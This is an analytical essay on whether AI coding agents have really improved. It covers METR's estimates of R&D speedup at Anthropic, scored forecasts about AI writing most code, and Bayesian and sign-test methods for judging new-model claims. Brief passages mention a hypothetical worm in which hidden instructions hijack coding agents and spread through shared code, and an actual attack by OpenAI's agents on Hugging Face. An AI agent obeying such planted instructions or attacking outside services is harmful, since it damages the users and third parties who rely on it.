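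The 1.4 may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The public version of the index also offers little support for a doubling, since the scores of leading models rose no faster after GPT-5 than before it, but it leaves out unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

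METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7, close to the 1.77 from Kwa's model. The two methods are quite different, but both have such wide margins of error that the agreement could easily be luck. Their baselines also differ, since Kwa compares with a time before coding agents, while METR's earlier period includes most of 2025, when Claude Code was already in use.

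Outsiders cannot check the whole case. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. It may, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

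Anthropic's statements show how much wording can matter when an estimate is near a round number. In a public report in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate of the speedup was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR used numbers from that version to calculate that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

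None of this shows what an ordinary programmer gains from a new Claude model. Anthropic's staff get models before anyone else, and some of them built the tools. Their average is probably closer to CircleCI's top 5% than to its median.

### Crediting one generation

Surveys are too infrequent to show which model changed people's views. Between Stack Overflow's two questions about agents, Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and any of them could have done so. But surveys can rule out some explanations. DORA's survey, which ended on 21 July 2025 (Google, 2025), found AI users' delivery catching up, so something had improved for many teams months before the release of the models that supposedly made agents work.

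Anthropic's code volume was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. The steepest rise, in the first quarter of 2026, came just after the release of Opus 4.5, when many programmers elsewhere were also changing their habits. But Anthropic's staff also had Mythos Preview that quarter, long before the public could use a model of its class. The rise could be due to Mythos Preview or to people learning what Opus 4.5 could do.

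The index has a similar problem, because the speed-up it shows depends on where the trend is split. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published estimates for different break points. With the break at Opus 4.5, scores rose 1.86 times as fast afterwards. With the break at Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, they rose 4.28 times as fast, and Opus 4.5 falls in the slower period.

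Anthropic's success rate for its employees' Claude Code sessions is the record closest to what programmers mean by "finally useful". A session counts as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. A programmer who needed a success rate between those figures to break even would have gone from losing time to saving it. But a Claude model judged the sessions, and the employees chose which problems to hand over, so the rate could have risen because the models got better or because people learned what to ask for.

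## Forecasts that AI would write most code

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). Most claims about AI and programming describe the present, which leaves room to argue, but this forecast had a deadline and could be checked in September 2025.

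A few other people have made similar public forecasts. Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Willison published his own list in January 2026, in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, gave a more cautious forecast for early 2027 in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, and one of his readers on the forum LessWrong leaned towards a slowdown. All the forecasts in the table were public before the outcome, concern how much or how well AI would program, and fall due by early 2027. The last three are sceptical.

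| Who and when | Words | Deadline | What would count as success | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025 | "90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | 90% of merged code, at least at Anthropic | Missed: about 50% there in October 2025 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | We "may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Nothing definite, because of "may" | Can't fail as worded |
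| Zuckerberg, April 2025 | "maybe half the development is going to be done by AI" (one project) | April 2026 | Half the work on that project | Can't be scored without Meta's figures |
| Willison, January 2026 | "It will become undeniable that LLMs write good code" | January 2027 | Informed critics stop calling the code junk | Largely right, but vague |
| LessWrong reader, September 2025 | "more likely to slow down by 2027 than to speed up" | Start of 2027 | Time horizons double more slowly than in 2024–25 | Almost certainly wrong: they doubled faster |
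| Greenblatt, late 2025 | Agents usually manage "a full work day" of an engineer's work, and no more than that | Early 2027 | No big overshoot | Too cautious on METR's tests, unclear on real work |
| Willison, January 2026 | "A 'Challenger disaster' for coding agent security" | January 2027 | A catastrophe caused by a coding agent | Arguable |

Greenblatt is sceptical only about speed. He puts the chance that AI takes over the world within ten years at about 20%. The table leaves out people who only dispute what today's models can do, because they have given no date to check.

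Zuckerberg predicted more than Amodei did, since half the development of a project is much more than half its lines, but he hedged with both "probably" and "maybe". Willison forecast good code in his heading, but his explanation mostly argues against the belief that the code is "all junk", which is much easier to refute. Woolf's change of mind the following month fits the weaker claim that the code is not all junk. Whether the code is good is still open to dispute, given how many test-passing patches METR's maintainers rejected.

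Willison admitted that he predicts a disaster, a headline-grabbing attack on AI agents, every six months and that it never happens. His worst case was a worm, in which hidden instructions take over one programmer's agent and spread through shared code. In July 2026 he reviewed his predictions after a week of what he called accidental cybersecurity attacks, including one by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. That attack was serious, but no attacker had hijacked the agents, so his prediction was at most half right.

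### Ninety per cent of whose code?

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. He was answering a question about jobs, and Fortune (2025) took him to mean all the code produced. On that reading he missed by a mile. In January 2026, four months after the deadline, Fortune (2026) put the AI share at about 20% to 40% in most businesses other than Anthropic. The Information had asked Claude for a verdict soon after the six months ran out. Claude gave its maker's chief executive an F, estimating that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. (A chatbot's reading of industry surveys is not much of a measurement, though it lands in the same range.)

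However, the forecast had already come true when he made it if you count only certain companies. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* reports that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, said AI tools had written at least 95% of the code at roughly a quarter of the start-ups it backed in the winter of 2025.

Greenblatt tested the forecast under the interpretation he considered most charitable, that Amodei meant code at Anthropic. In October 2025, he estimated in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that AI wrote about half of the lines merged there, based on public statements and private conversations with staff. A minority of teams had reached 90%.

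Amodei's account varied. In September he said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic, a range that fits either a failed forecast or a correct one. In October he called the forecast "absolutely true" within the company, but when his interviewer pressed him, he said it held "on many teams" and "not uniformly". Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code and so had reason to give a high number, told NPR that month only that Claude Code wrote most of the code. He declined to give a percentage, saying the company was "still working on the science".

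So the forecast failed even on the generous interpretation. Greenblatt interprets Amodei as having meant roughly a 65% chance of success within six months. Greenblatt had expected the forecast to fail, and guesses that he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit, a respectable but modest margin. This means he would have given failure slightly more than twice the 35% probability that Amodei did.

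The numbers have since caught up a good deal.

| Whose code | Around the deadline | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most businesses | 20% to 40% | 47% (survey of developers) |
| Google, new code | 50% | 75% (April) |
| Anthropic, merged code | about 50% | more than 80% (May) |

The survey figure is from JetBrains, as reported by Cross (2026) in *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*. Google's figures are from EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Agents opened over 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Rojas (2026) in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. Across the industry, then, AI still writes well under 90% of code, fifteen months after the deadline.

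Anthropic has probably reached 90%. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) gives 80% for May, up from the low single digits in February 2025. The Decoder (2026) covered the same report, with over 90% in its headline and more than 80% in its text. In late October, when Anthropic filed to go public, the headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) gave 90% for Claude's code, which may not be the same as all of Anthropic's code. If we accept that figure, Amodei's forecast came true at his own company within nineteen months, rather than the three to six he predicted. Greenblatt's guess in October 2025 had been nine to fifteen months.

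### What counts as written by AI

Even with the company settled, "written by AI" can mean several things. Suppose a programmer merges 1,000 lines in a week. An agent wrote 500 of them, the programmer typed 300, and the other 200 are suggestions that popped up in the editor and that the programmer accepted. During the same week the agent also wrote 2,000 lines of throwaway scripts, which ran once and never went into the project. The AI share is

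- 50% if only the agent's merged lines count
- 70% if accepted suggestions count too
- 90% if the scripts count as well

Everyone in this example is being honest. Greenblatt thinks something similar happened at Anthropic, where AI's share of the code in October 2025 was probably closer to 90% than to 50%, counting every script that was of any use. He prefers to count only merged lines, because people usually mean those when they ask how much code an engineer writes.

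Whether accepted suggestions count as AI-written code matters most for older claims. If they count in full, Copilot was already writing about 80% of Karpathy's code in 2022. Surveys can use even looser definitions. The software company Sonar asked 1,149 professionals what share of code AI had "generated or significantly assisted", and their average answer for 2025 was 42%. That wording could include a line that a person wrote after asking a model for advice.

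### Lines and work

Suppose instead that a programmer keeps writing 100 lines a day, as before, and an agent adds 900 lines for charts and diagnostic tools that nobody would otherwise have built. AI then writes 90% of the code without replacing any of the programmer's work.

Even a 90% AI share of merged code is weak evidence of how much human coding has disappeared at Anthropic, because the total has grown eightfold. If Claude wrote 80% of that larger total, the remaining 20% would be 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 times as much code as an engineer used to produce in total. At 90%, the remainder would still be 0.8 times the old amount. The true share may well be higher, and some engineers there certainly type very little. Cherny said in January 2026 that he had written no code for more than two months (Nolan 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*).

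The share of code written by AI is even weaker evidence about productivity. If work were proportional to lines of code, an AI share of 90% would make people ten times as productive, which is roughly what Amodei claimed for his teams in October 2025. Greenblatt guessed that the multiple was less than two. A reader of his post objected that this would require a large drop in the quality of merged code, and expected a multiple of at least four. I agree with Greenblatt's reasoning more than with any of the numbers, because code can be sound and still not be worth much.

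In the original interview, Amodei said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure. He never said they would be out of work by September. In October he said that if Claude writes 90% of the code, "you need just as many software engineers", or perhaps more. Some people changed the claims when they repeated them. According to State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents*, one widely shared post changed the figure from 80% of merged code to 80% of engineers. In his twelve-month forecast, Amodei used the word "may", but a caption in Fortune's original report had him saying that AI *will* write all code within a year.

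### "This one will be the real scale-up"

AI researchers have their own version of "this model is finally the good one". Greenblatt described and rejected it in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (September 2025). He kept hearing that companies had used a lot of computing power for reinforcement learning (RL) but had trained on poor environments (practice tasks, each with a program that checks the result). Once companies got good environments, the argument went, ability would leap ahead of the existing trend.

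Greenblatt replied that companies had been improving their environments all along, and that these improvements had helped produce the trend. Each advance looks to insiders big enough to break the trend, but the trend is the sum of such advances, and progress would have slowed without them. He counted only about two advances in twenty years that had massively broken the trend.

One objection was that companies had only just started to take environments seriously. He answered that the extra effort would have to come from some other project that was probably almost as useful. Another objection was that companies were botching their training runs and would soon fix their mistakes. He estimated that even a fourfold gain in effective computing power is worth only about half a year of progress. He expected better environments to matter a lot. A company could spend $1 billion on them, enough for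 a million at $1,000 each. But he didn't expect a sudden jump.

Greenblatt expected that in three years models would complete half of the easily checked, self-contained tasks that take a professional a month. Starting from GPT-5's time horizon, that implies the horizon doubles about every six months. METR's recent estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months, which would bring month-long tasks within reach around mid-2027, more than a year earlier than he expected. He had already seen that progress was faster than his forecast when, in April 2026, he published *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* with Redwood Research. In it he roughly doubled his probability that AI research and development would be fully automated by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a bit below 30%. He also expected time horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy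 to check.

So he was wrong about the pace, at least for tasks of that kind. His old view was more accurate at 80% reliability. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that the best public models of spring 2026 could complete tasks of a bit over an hour at that reliability, up from 25 minutes for GPT-5 the previous August. That is a doubling every five or six months.

It is harder to tell whether better environments caused the faster progress. Willison attributed the good agents of late 2025 to this kind of training, but one reader of Greenblatt's April post argued that models do well on enormous tasks partly because such tasks split easily into pieces that an agent can delegate. The gains also came over several releases, from Opus 4.5 to Mythos and beyond. Anyone who said in September 2025 that the next increase would be the one that mattered can now choose whichever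 of these gains looks best, because the claim didn't specify which increase.

### How the forecasts missed

Almost nobody in this group got the direction wrong. The LessWrong reader came closest to doing so, but said only that a slowdown was more likely than a speed-up.

The forecast dates were much less accurate, some too early and others too late. Amodei's was early by a year or more, even for his own company. In early 2026 he told Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin is reasonable for a forecast about the decade but too wide for one about the next six months. Greenblatt's date was too late, and Ajeya Cotra also underestimated the pace. She forecast software time horizons in mid-January 2026 and found her forecast clearly too conservative by early March, according to Planned Obsolescence (2026). In AI Futures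 Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster brought forward the date at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than lose its AI, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Willison had predicted that someone would build a web browser mostly with AI within three years. Within three weeks, one person using one agent had built a basic browser in three days that could display Willison's blog, and Willison raised his forecast to a production-grade browser by 2029.

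The optimistic forecasts mislead most when they are used to infer how much work AI will replace from how much code it will write, an inference often encouraged by the people repeating them. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) summarises a study of more than 700 software firms, which found that agents greatly increased the amount of code developers produced but not the amount of software their companies shipped. Amodei also predicted that AI would eventually take over the programmer's remaining tasks, but he gave no date, so that prediction can't be scored.

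These forecasts don't amount to a track record. Of the four optimistic ones in the table, only two can be scored, and one was right and the other wrong. The forecasters who were too cautious are not independent of each other either. Greenblatt thanks Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project for comments on his check of Amodei's forecast, and they all watch the same METR charts. Even if they were independent and as likely to be early as late, three forecasters would all err in the same direction a quarter of the time. The result also depends heavily on which forecasts are chosen. People remember Amodei's because it was so bold. Willison's list for 2026 makes him look good, but he wrote of his list from a year earlier, "With hindsight I did very badly" (Willison 2026, *Oxide and Friends Predictions 2026, today at 4pm PT*).

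## How to weigh the next claim

The next model will get enthusiastic reviews too, and a forecaster needs some way of deciding how much they should count. The standard tool is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. It works on odds, so a 30% chance becomes odds of 30 to 70, and

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The claim has to be narrow enough to be true or false. Suppose it is that a new model crosses a programmer's usefulness threshold for one kind of work, such as fixing bugs in a large web application. The following inputs are assumptions chosen to show the method, and nobody has measured them:

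- Before any reports arrive, the chance that the model crosses the threshold is 30%.
- General praise appears online with probability 0.95 if the model crosses the threshold and 0.80 if it doesn't.
- A known sceptic tries the model on similar work and reports favourably with probability 0.40 if it crosses the threshold and 0.08 if it doesn't.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the model crosses the threshold |
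|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 30% |
| General praise | 0.95 / 0.80 = 1.19 | 34% |
| No general praise | 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25 | 10% |
| Sceptic reports favourably | 0.40 / 0.08 = 5 | 68% |
| Sceptic doesn't | 0.60 / 0.92 = 0.65 | 22% |

General praise is very weak evidence because it would probably have appeared whether or not the claim was true. *Two Beliefs About Coding Agents* (Breunig, 2026) argues that coding agents really do things that were hard to imagine a year earlier, but that social media rewards the most outlandish stories about them, such as people running 12 agents at once for days.

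Silence about a new model would be much more informative than praise. Overcoming Bias' *Calibrate Your Ad Response* illustrates this with car ads. If you expect an ad to make you like the car more, you are biased, because on average new information should leave your estimate where it was. In the example, praise appears 84.5% of the time and adds almost four percentage points, while silence occurs 15.5% of the time and subtracts about 20, so the average change is zero. Someone who thinks more of a model when people praise it, but no less of it when they don't, will end up too optimistic about every model.

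Missing evidence counts against a claim only if there has been time for it to appear. In 2025 the programmer Mike Judge asked why, if AI made so many developers so productive, there was no flood of new apps, games and websites. Searls (2025), in *I've got your shovelware right here*, objected that much of Judge's data ended in March or April 2025, just when the tools "finally became worth a damn". The objection to the data is fair, but it also adds another date to the many given for when the tools supposedly became good.

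The sceptic's report is such strong evidence because a sceptic rarely praises a model that doesn't help. If the probability of such praise were 0.20 instead of 0.08, the same report would raise the estimate from 30% to only 46%. Political scientists have reasoned similarly about advisers. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, follows an earlier model by Calvert in arguing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can give a leader information that a neutral adviser can't. By the same logic, an Anthropic employee who calls a new Claude model useless for some job deserves more attention than one who calls it wonderful.

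However, the likelihood ratio is 5 only if the forecaster picks the sceptic before knowing the verdict. Suppose 50 sceptics independently try a model that doesn't cross the threshold. Each has an 8% chance of liking it, so the chance that at least one does is 98%. If the forecaster hears about "a sceptic who changed his mind" because somebody went looking for one, the ratio is only about 1.02.

### Ten reports, one source

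Suppose ten people praise the new model. A forecaster who treats their reports as independent will multiply the odds by 1.19 ten times, which raises 30% to about 70%. But if nine of them are repeating what the tenth wrote, the forecast should still be 34%. The mistake is larger with strong reports. Two independent reports from sceptics, both chosen in advance, would raise 30% to 91%, but if one sceptic just trusted the other, the forecast should still be 68%.

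Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people make this mistake when they know exactly how the sources are connected. Participants used estimates from four computers to guess how many items were in an imaginary container, and earned more for accurate guesses. In one round the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. In one condition, participants saw those four numbers. In the other, they saw the first computer's 12 and then the average of 12 with each of the other estimates (10.5, 11 and 6). They could recover the original estimates with a little arithmetic. Anyone who simply averaged the four numbers shown got 9.88, because the 12 was included in all of them.

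Most participants either accounted correctly for the connection between messages or largely ignored it. The mistake almost disappeared when there were fewer messages, or when participants saw both versions of the problem and could notice the difference. So people can usually do the calculation, but they don't think to look for the connection. A forecaster can look for it by writing down whom each report's author had been reading.

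People also fail to apply what they know. In the four experiments in *The Illusion of Consensus*, participants were as confident in a conclusion that rested on one original source as in one that rested on several, even right after saying that several sources were more believable. *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* describes a later study in which 78 American adults read mock social media posts. Most found posts that shared a source as convincing as posts with separate sources, but some found the posts with separate sources more convincing.

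Luu's colleagues kept recommending "caveman mode" for coding agents. It makes a model answer in as few words as possible and supposedly cuts costs without hurting the results. Reddit users and a popular YouTuber recommended it too. Luu asked whether anyone at work had run a comparison, and mentioned that the mode's creator had called it a joke. A colleague linked to an analysis they had "only skimmed", which turned out to be AI-generated spam with numerous errors.

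Reports can also be linked even when nobody has copied anyone else. Many people tried agents during the same Christmas break, and many will judge the next model from the same launch-day demonstrations. If those demonstrations are misleading, many honest viewers will make the same mistake.

The Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman is a harder case. In 2025 he joked about how recently the kernel's security team had received a report of a bug that AI had made up, and said such reports came about once a week, according to LWN's *Quote of the week* (2025). By April 2026 he was saying that good reports had replaced the "AI slop": "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched" (Willison, 2026). According to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman Says AI Tools Now Useful, Finding Real Bugs*, he said that security teams at all the major open-source projects were seeing the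 same change, and that these teams talk to each other often.

Those teams probably share an interpretation, and one team's remark about an improvement could lead the others to look for it. But each team receives its own bug reports and can check whether the bugs exist, so their agreement is considerably stronger evidence than agreement among ten people who read the same blog. It is still evidence about finding bugs, not about writing software, and the people submitting the reports may have changed along with the tools.

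In May 2026, Notebookcheck reported that maintainers of several open-source projects, including parts of the Linux ecosystem, were struggling with a growing number of inaccurate or duplicated AI reports. That doesn't necessarily contradict Kroah-Hartman. If a project used to get ten AI reports a month, one of them real, and now gets 100, half of them real, the reports have become far more reliable, but the maintainers have 50 bad ones to deal with instead of nine.

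### "They said this last time"

A new claim isn't necessarily false because people said the same about the last model, though this is the most common argument against new claims. The blog Astral Codex Ten criticizes a similar argument about the risks of AI, that people once worried needlessly about coffee. One case of needless worry shows only that such cases exist, which everyone knew, and it should hardly change anyone's mind if the speaker picked it to suit the argument. The speaker would have a stronger argument if they showed by counting that false alarms are more common than justified ones, but hardly anyone does this.

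Someone who recalls an overexcited 2023 post about AI programming has found at most one false claim among thousands, since the post may have been true for the person who wrote it.

Repetition makes a speaker's next report weaker evidence. Suppose a programmer has announced after each of the last ten releases that this one is finally good. He would say the same of the eleventh model whether or not it crossed the threshold, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and the forecaster should ignore his report and stay at 30%. The report would lower that estimate only if he were more likely to praise a bad model than a good one.

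Past failures can justify lowering the 30% itself. A team that has tested ten models on the same job and found none of them useful might start from 10% or less. But it should also check whether the models were improving. If success rates rose from 5% to 45% over those ten models and the team needs 50%, the next model has a much better chance than one in ten.

The number of people praising a model is informative only with some idea of how many tried it and how many of them would have complained if it had failed. Suppose 1,000 programmers try a model. If 2% of them are impressed by every model, there will be 20 glowing posts even if it helped nobody else. If the model really is useful and 5% write glowing posts, there will be 50. A forecaster who reads ten of these posts can't tell which case applies. Even ten independent reports about prototypes are weak evidence about payment systems.

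A series of claims can be good evidence of progress, however. Compare two programmers:

| Year | First programmer | Second programmer |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | "It can finally write my tests." | "It can write my tests." |
| 2024 | "It can finally write my tests." | "It can add a small feature." |
| 2025 | "It can finally write my tests." | "It can port a library." |

The first programmer's later claims undermine the earlier ones, but the second programmer's do not. A series of claims like the second's would be unlikely if the models had not improved. Max Woolf's account is like the second programmer's, because each of his projects was more ambitious than the last (Willison, 2026).

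The second programmer may still be wrong about the cause. Perhaps he got better at using agents, or stopped reading their code. Giving an old model one of the recent tasks would help to test this. If the old model now succeeds, the programmer has improved and the new model deserves less of the credit. It also matters whether he reports his failures, because somebody who tries 30 ambitious projects a year and publishes only the best one will appear to make steady progress when he was just lucky.

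O'Shei (2026), in *Real AI inflection points alter system architecture*, suggests looking back over a year and asking which failures "quietly stopped happening". That is a better question than whether the new model is impressive, because a programmer can answer it from an old list of complaints and may find that every failure on the list still happens.

### Which reports to read first

Five features make a report more informative. Their ranking is a judgement based on how hard it would be to write the same report about a model that didn't help.

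1. A checkable result. Willison's collection of posts about November 2025, as preserved in Willison (2026), includes a change to Shopify's template software Liquid that made it 53% faster at reading and rendering templates. Other people can run both versions, so it hardly matters whether the person reporting this is an enthusiast. They would still have to check that the new version does everything the old one did.
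2. A stated comparison, preferably one in which an older model failed at the same thing under the same conditions. Without it, a reader can learn that the new model is good but not that it is better.
3. A record of past negative verdicts. Kroah-Hartman's complaints from 2025 show that he was capable of saying no. One programmer's history on the forum Hacker News is even more detailed: ChatGPT was wrong over 70% of the time and not worth using, later autocomplete tools got in the way, and early Cursor had some uses but needed too much help finding the right files. Praise from that person would mean something, particularly if it explained which of those problems had gone away.
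4. A cost to the speaker. A programmer who has to retract a public opinion, or praise a competitor's product, has a reason to be sure first. This ranks lower because outsiders often misjudge the cost. A dramatic conversion can bring a blogger more readers than consistency would.
5. A named task. On its own this is weak, since promoters name tasks too. But a reader needs it to judge whether the report concerns similar work, and a checkable result or a proper comparison isn't possible without one.

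In a February 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy wrote that agents "basically didn't work before December". He was making a comparison, and he had been critical before, but the sentence names neither a task nor a model. Woolf (2026) does better in *An AI agent coding skeptic tries AI agent coding, in excessive detail*. He starts by complaining about posts that rely on "vague anecdata", and says his colleagues wanted to know whether Opus 4.5 was a significant improvement on Sonnet 4.5. He then names projects he produced.

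Mixed reports deserve more attention than they get. *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* (2026) names its models (Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at medium effort), describes how the writer ran them, and explains the job, which involved converting a program-analysis tool's results into a particular format and improving the evaluation around it. Claude Code wrote perfect code when the instructions were very concrete and made a fair first template, but was unreliable at planning and design. These details let programmers estimate how much of their own week is work the agent does well, which they can't do from a claim like "game changer".

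### A trial of one's own

Programmers can also test a claim on their own work. In 2025 Judge estimated how long each task would take by hand, then flipped a coin to decide whether to use AI. After six weeks the results were not statistically significant, and he reckoned he would need another four months to learn whether AI was speeding him up or slowing him down, according to an account quoted in Kling's *AI and Software Productivity*. Mason (2025), in *Where's the Shovelware?*, quotes a median slowdown of 21%, which could have been chance, though Judge was sure that he wasn't working twice as fast. He relied on his own estimates of the time by hand, but he made them before he knew whether he would use AI, which avoids part of the gap between people's impressions and measured times.

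Six weeks wasn't enough because tasks differ so much. When one bug takes 20 minutes and the next takes two days, a programmer has to fix many bugs to see the effect of a tool. A programmer can find out sooner whether a new model beats the old one, because both models can be given the same task. A person doing a task a second time would remember it from the first.

1. Choose 20 tasks you have already completed, in roughly the mix that normally comes up, before trying the new model on any of them. Restore the code to its earlier state and remove the later history, where an agent might find the answer. If the code is public, prefer recent tasks, because the newer model may have seen older solutions in training.
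2. Run both models in the same harness, with the same instructions, three times on each task. Count a task as solved if at least two of the three attempts succeed.
3. Get a colleague or a script to remove the models' names and shuffle the 120 results. Grade each one by whether you would accept it into the project.
4. Record the minutes you spend on instructions, checking and repairs.

The same harness matters because otherwise the comparison has two possible explanations. In *first time vibecoding*, a senior engineer's second attempt at building something with AI went better than the first. But in the weeks between them, Microsoft had overhauled the coding agents in the editor, and the engineer had also picked a different model on the strength of rumours and started a different project. (Someone choosing between two complete products should compare each in its own harness, since that is what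 they would be buying.)

Single runs are misleading. The first time Luu tested caveman mode on a task, it produced faster code and cost $12.10 instead of $23.10. Over 50 runs, the saving shrank to about a quarter and the code was only about 2% faster. On two other tasks, caveman mode probably made the results worse, and he concluded that it wasn't worth using. Blind grading also matters because, as Max Bittker told Luu, it is easy to be amazed by a new model and then discover that the old one was still running.

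The choice of tasks can also bias the trial. Suppose two models each solve any given task half of the time. A programmer collects 20 tasks that the old model failed once and gives them to the new one, which solves ten. The old model would also have solved about ten of them on a second attempt, so the apparent score of ten wins and no losses doesn't show that the new model is better. For a fair comparison, both models have to attempt every task afresh.

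To analyse the results, ignore the tasks that both models solved and those that neither did. If the models are equally good, each remaining task is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin flip. This is the exact sign test. Say the new model alone solved eight tasks and the old model alone solved one. Nine coin flips can come out in 2⁹ = 512 ways. In one of these the old model wins nothing, and in nine it wins exactly once. Doubling the total, because the old model could just as well have been the one in front, gives

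*p* = 2 × (1 + 9) / 512 ≈ 0.04

So two equal models would produce a result at least this lopsided about 4% of the time. With five tasks against one, the probability is 2 × (1 + 6) / 64, or about 22%, so that result could easily be luck.

| Solved only by the new model | Solved only by the old model | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.04 |

The three attempts at a task count as one result here. Counting them as three separate tasks would repeat the mistake of counting the ten linked reports separately.

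A trial of only 20 tasks often misses real improvements. If the new model alone would solve 35% of a programmer's tasks and the old one alone 5%, the new model is better by 30 percentage points, but the trial has only about a 45% chance of producing a *p* below 0.05. A result of five against one therefore doesn't show that the models are equally good. If they cost the same and switching is easy, the result is a decent reason to switch, because the programmer has to use one of them and the new one is ahead, but it doesn't justify announcing that everything has changed.

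The minutes of attention each task needs matter too. Suppose the old model solves half of the tasks and needs five minutes of attention for each, while the new one solves three-quarters but needs 12 because its changes are larger. By the break-even rule, the old model saves an average of 25 minutes on tasks that take an hour by hand, and the new one saves 33. On tasks that take 20 minutes by hand, the old model saves five minutes and the new one only three.

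The answer applies to one person's work. Kling guesses that Judge is among the top 2% of developers. Kling, a near-beginner, says Claude helped him finish a project in a couple of weeks that he thinks would otherwise have taken him years. Neither man's experience could replace someone else's own trial.

### When to test again

Grading 120 results at four minutes each takes eight hours, which is too long to repeat for every release. sahilds1 relays Willison's remark that the supposedly best model changed five times in November 2025 alone, and grading five full trials would have taken a working week.

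Whether a trial is worth it depends on what it costs and what it might save. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the new model would save two hours a week, and the programmer would otherwise keep the old one for another 26 weeks. The expected gain is

0.30 × 2 × 26 = 15.6 hours

which is more than the eight hours the trial takes. The trial pays as long as the chance is above about 15%. The earlier example can now be put to use. General praise raises the expected gain from 15.6 hours to 17.5, so the programmer should run the trial with or without it. If there is no praise at all, the gain drops to about five hours, and the programmer should skip the trial.

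The 26 weeks are the time until the programmer would have tested a new model anyway, not the time for which the new model stays useful. Someone who already plans to run a trial in six weeks gains only 0.30 × 2 × 6 = 3.6 hours by also running one today. Frequent testers therefore have less reason to rush to the next model than people who haven't tested one for a year.

A quick check beforehand can save most of the time a full trial takes. Suppose a programmer spends an hour trying the model on a few old failures, and runs the full trial only if the result is encouraging. Suppose also that the result is encouraging 80% of the time if the model would save those two hours a week, and 20% of the time if it wouldn't. At a 30% chance of success, checking first raises the expected net gain from 7.6 hours to 8.4. The difference is bigger for less promising models. At a 10% chance, going straight to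 the full trial loses 2.8 hours on average, while checking first gains about one. This is a good reason to keep a list of tasks that current models fail at, as Willison wished he had done when Opus 4.5 came out.

The same calculation applies to people who haven't started using agents. Luu thinks the warning they often hear, that they will be left behind, is wrong. Someone who starts *M* months late can be at most *M* months behind, and will be less far behind in practice because so much of what the early starters learned is already obsolete. For example, AI companies have since built into their tools the compile-and-test loop he ran in 2024. He didn't use agents heavily until late 2025, and began with what he calls the most naive possible method, yet by May 2026 people close to the cutting edge in San Francisco found parts of his workflow interesting.

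A little arithmetic supports him. Suppose people learn at a constant rate, but half of what they know about agents goes out of date every six months. After one year of practice, a late starter would have 80% as much current knowledge as someone with two years. If nothing went out of date, the figure would be 50%.

On the other side, Willison (2025), in *Here's how I use LLMs to help me write code*, called coding with language models difficult and unintuitive, and said that anyone who calls it easy is misleading people, probably by accident. One user with a couple of years of heavy practice still felt they were only scraping the surface. METR's first trial doesn't rule out that the skill takes hundreds of hours to learn. *The AI Engineering Skills Map In Detail* describes steering coding agents as a key skill, but one that is changing faster than the other main AI engineering skills. That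 rapid change supports Luu's case as much as Willison's.

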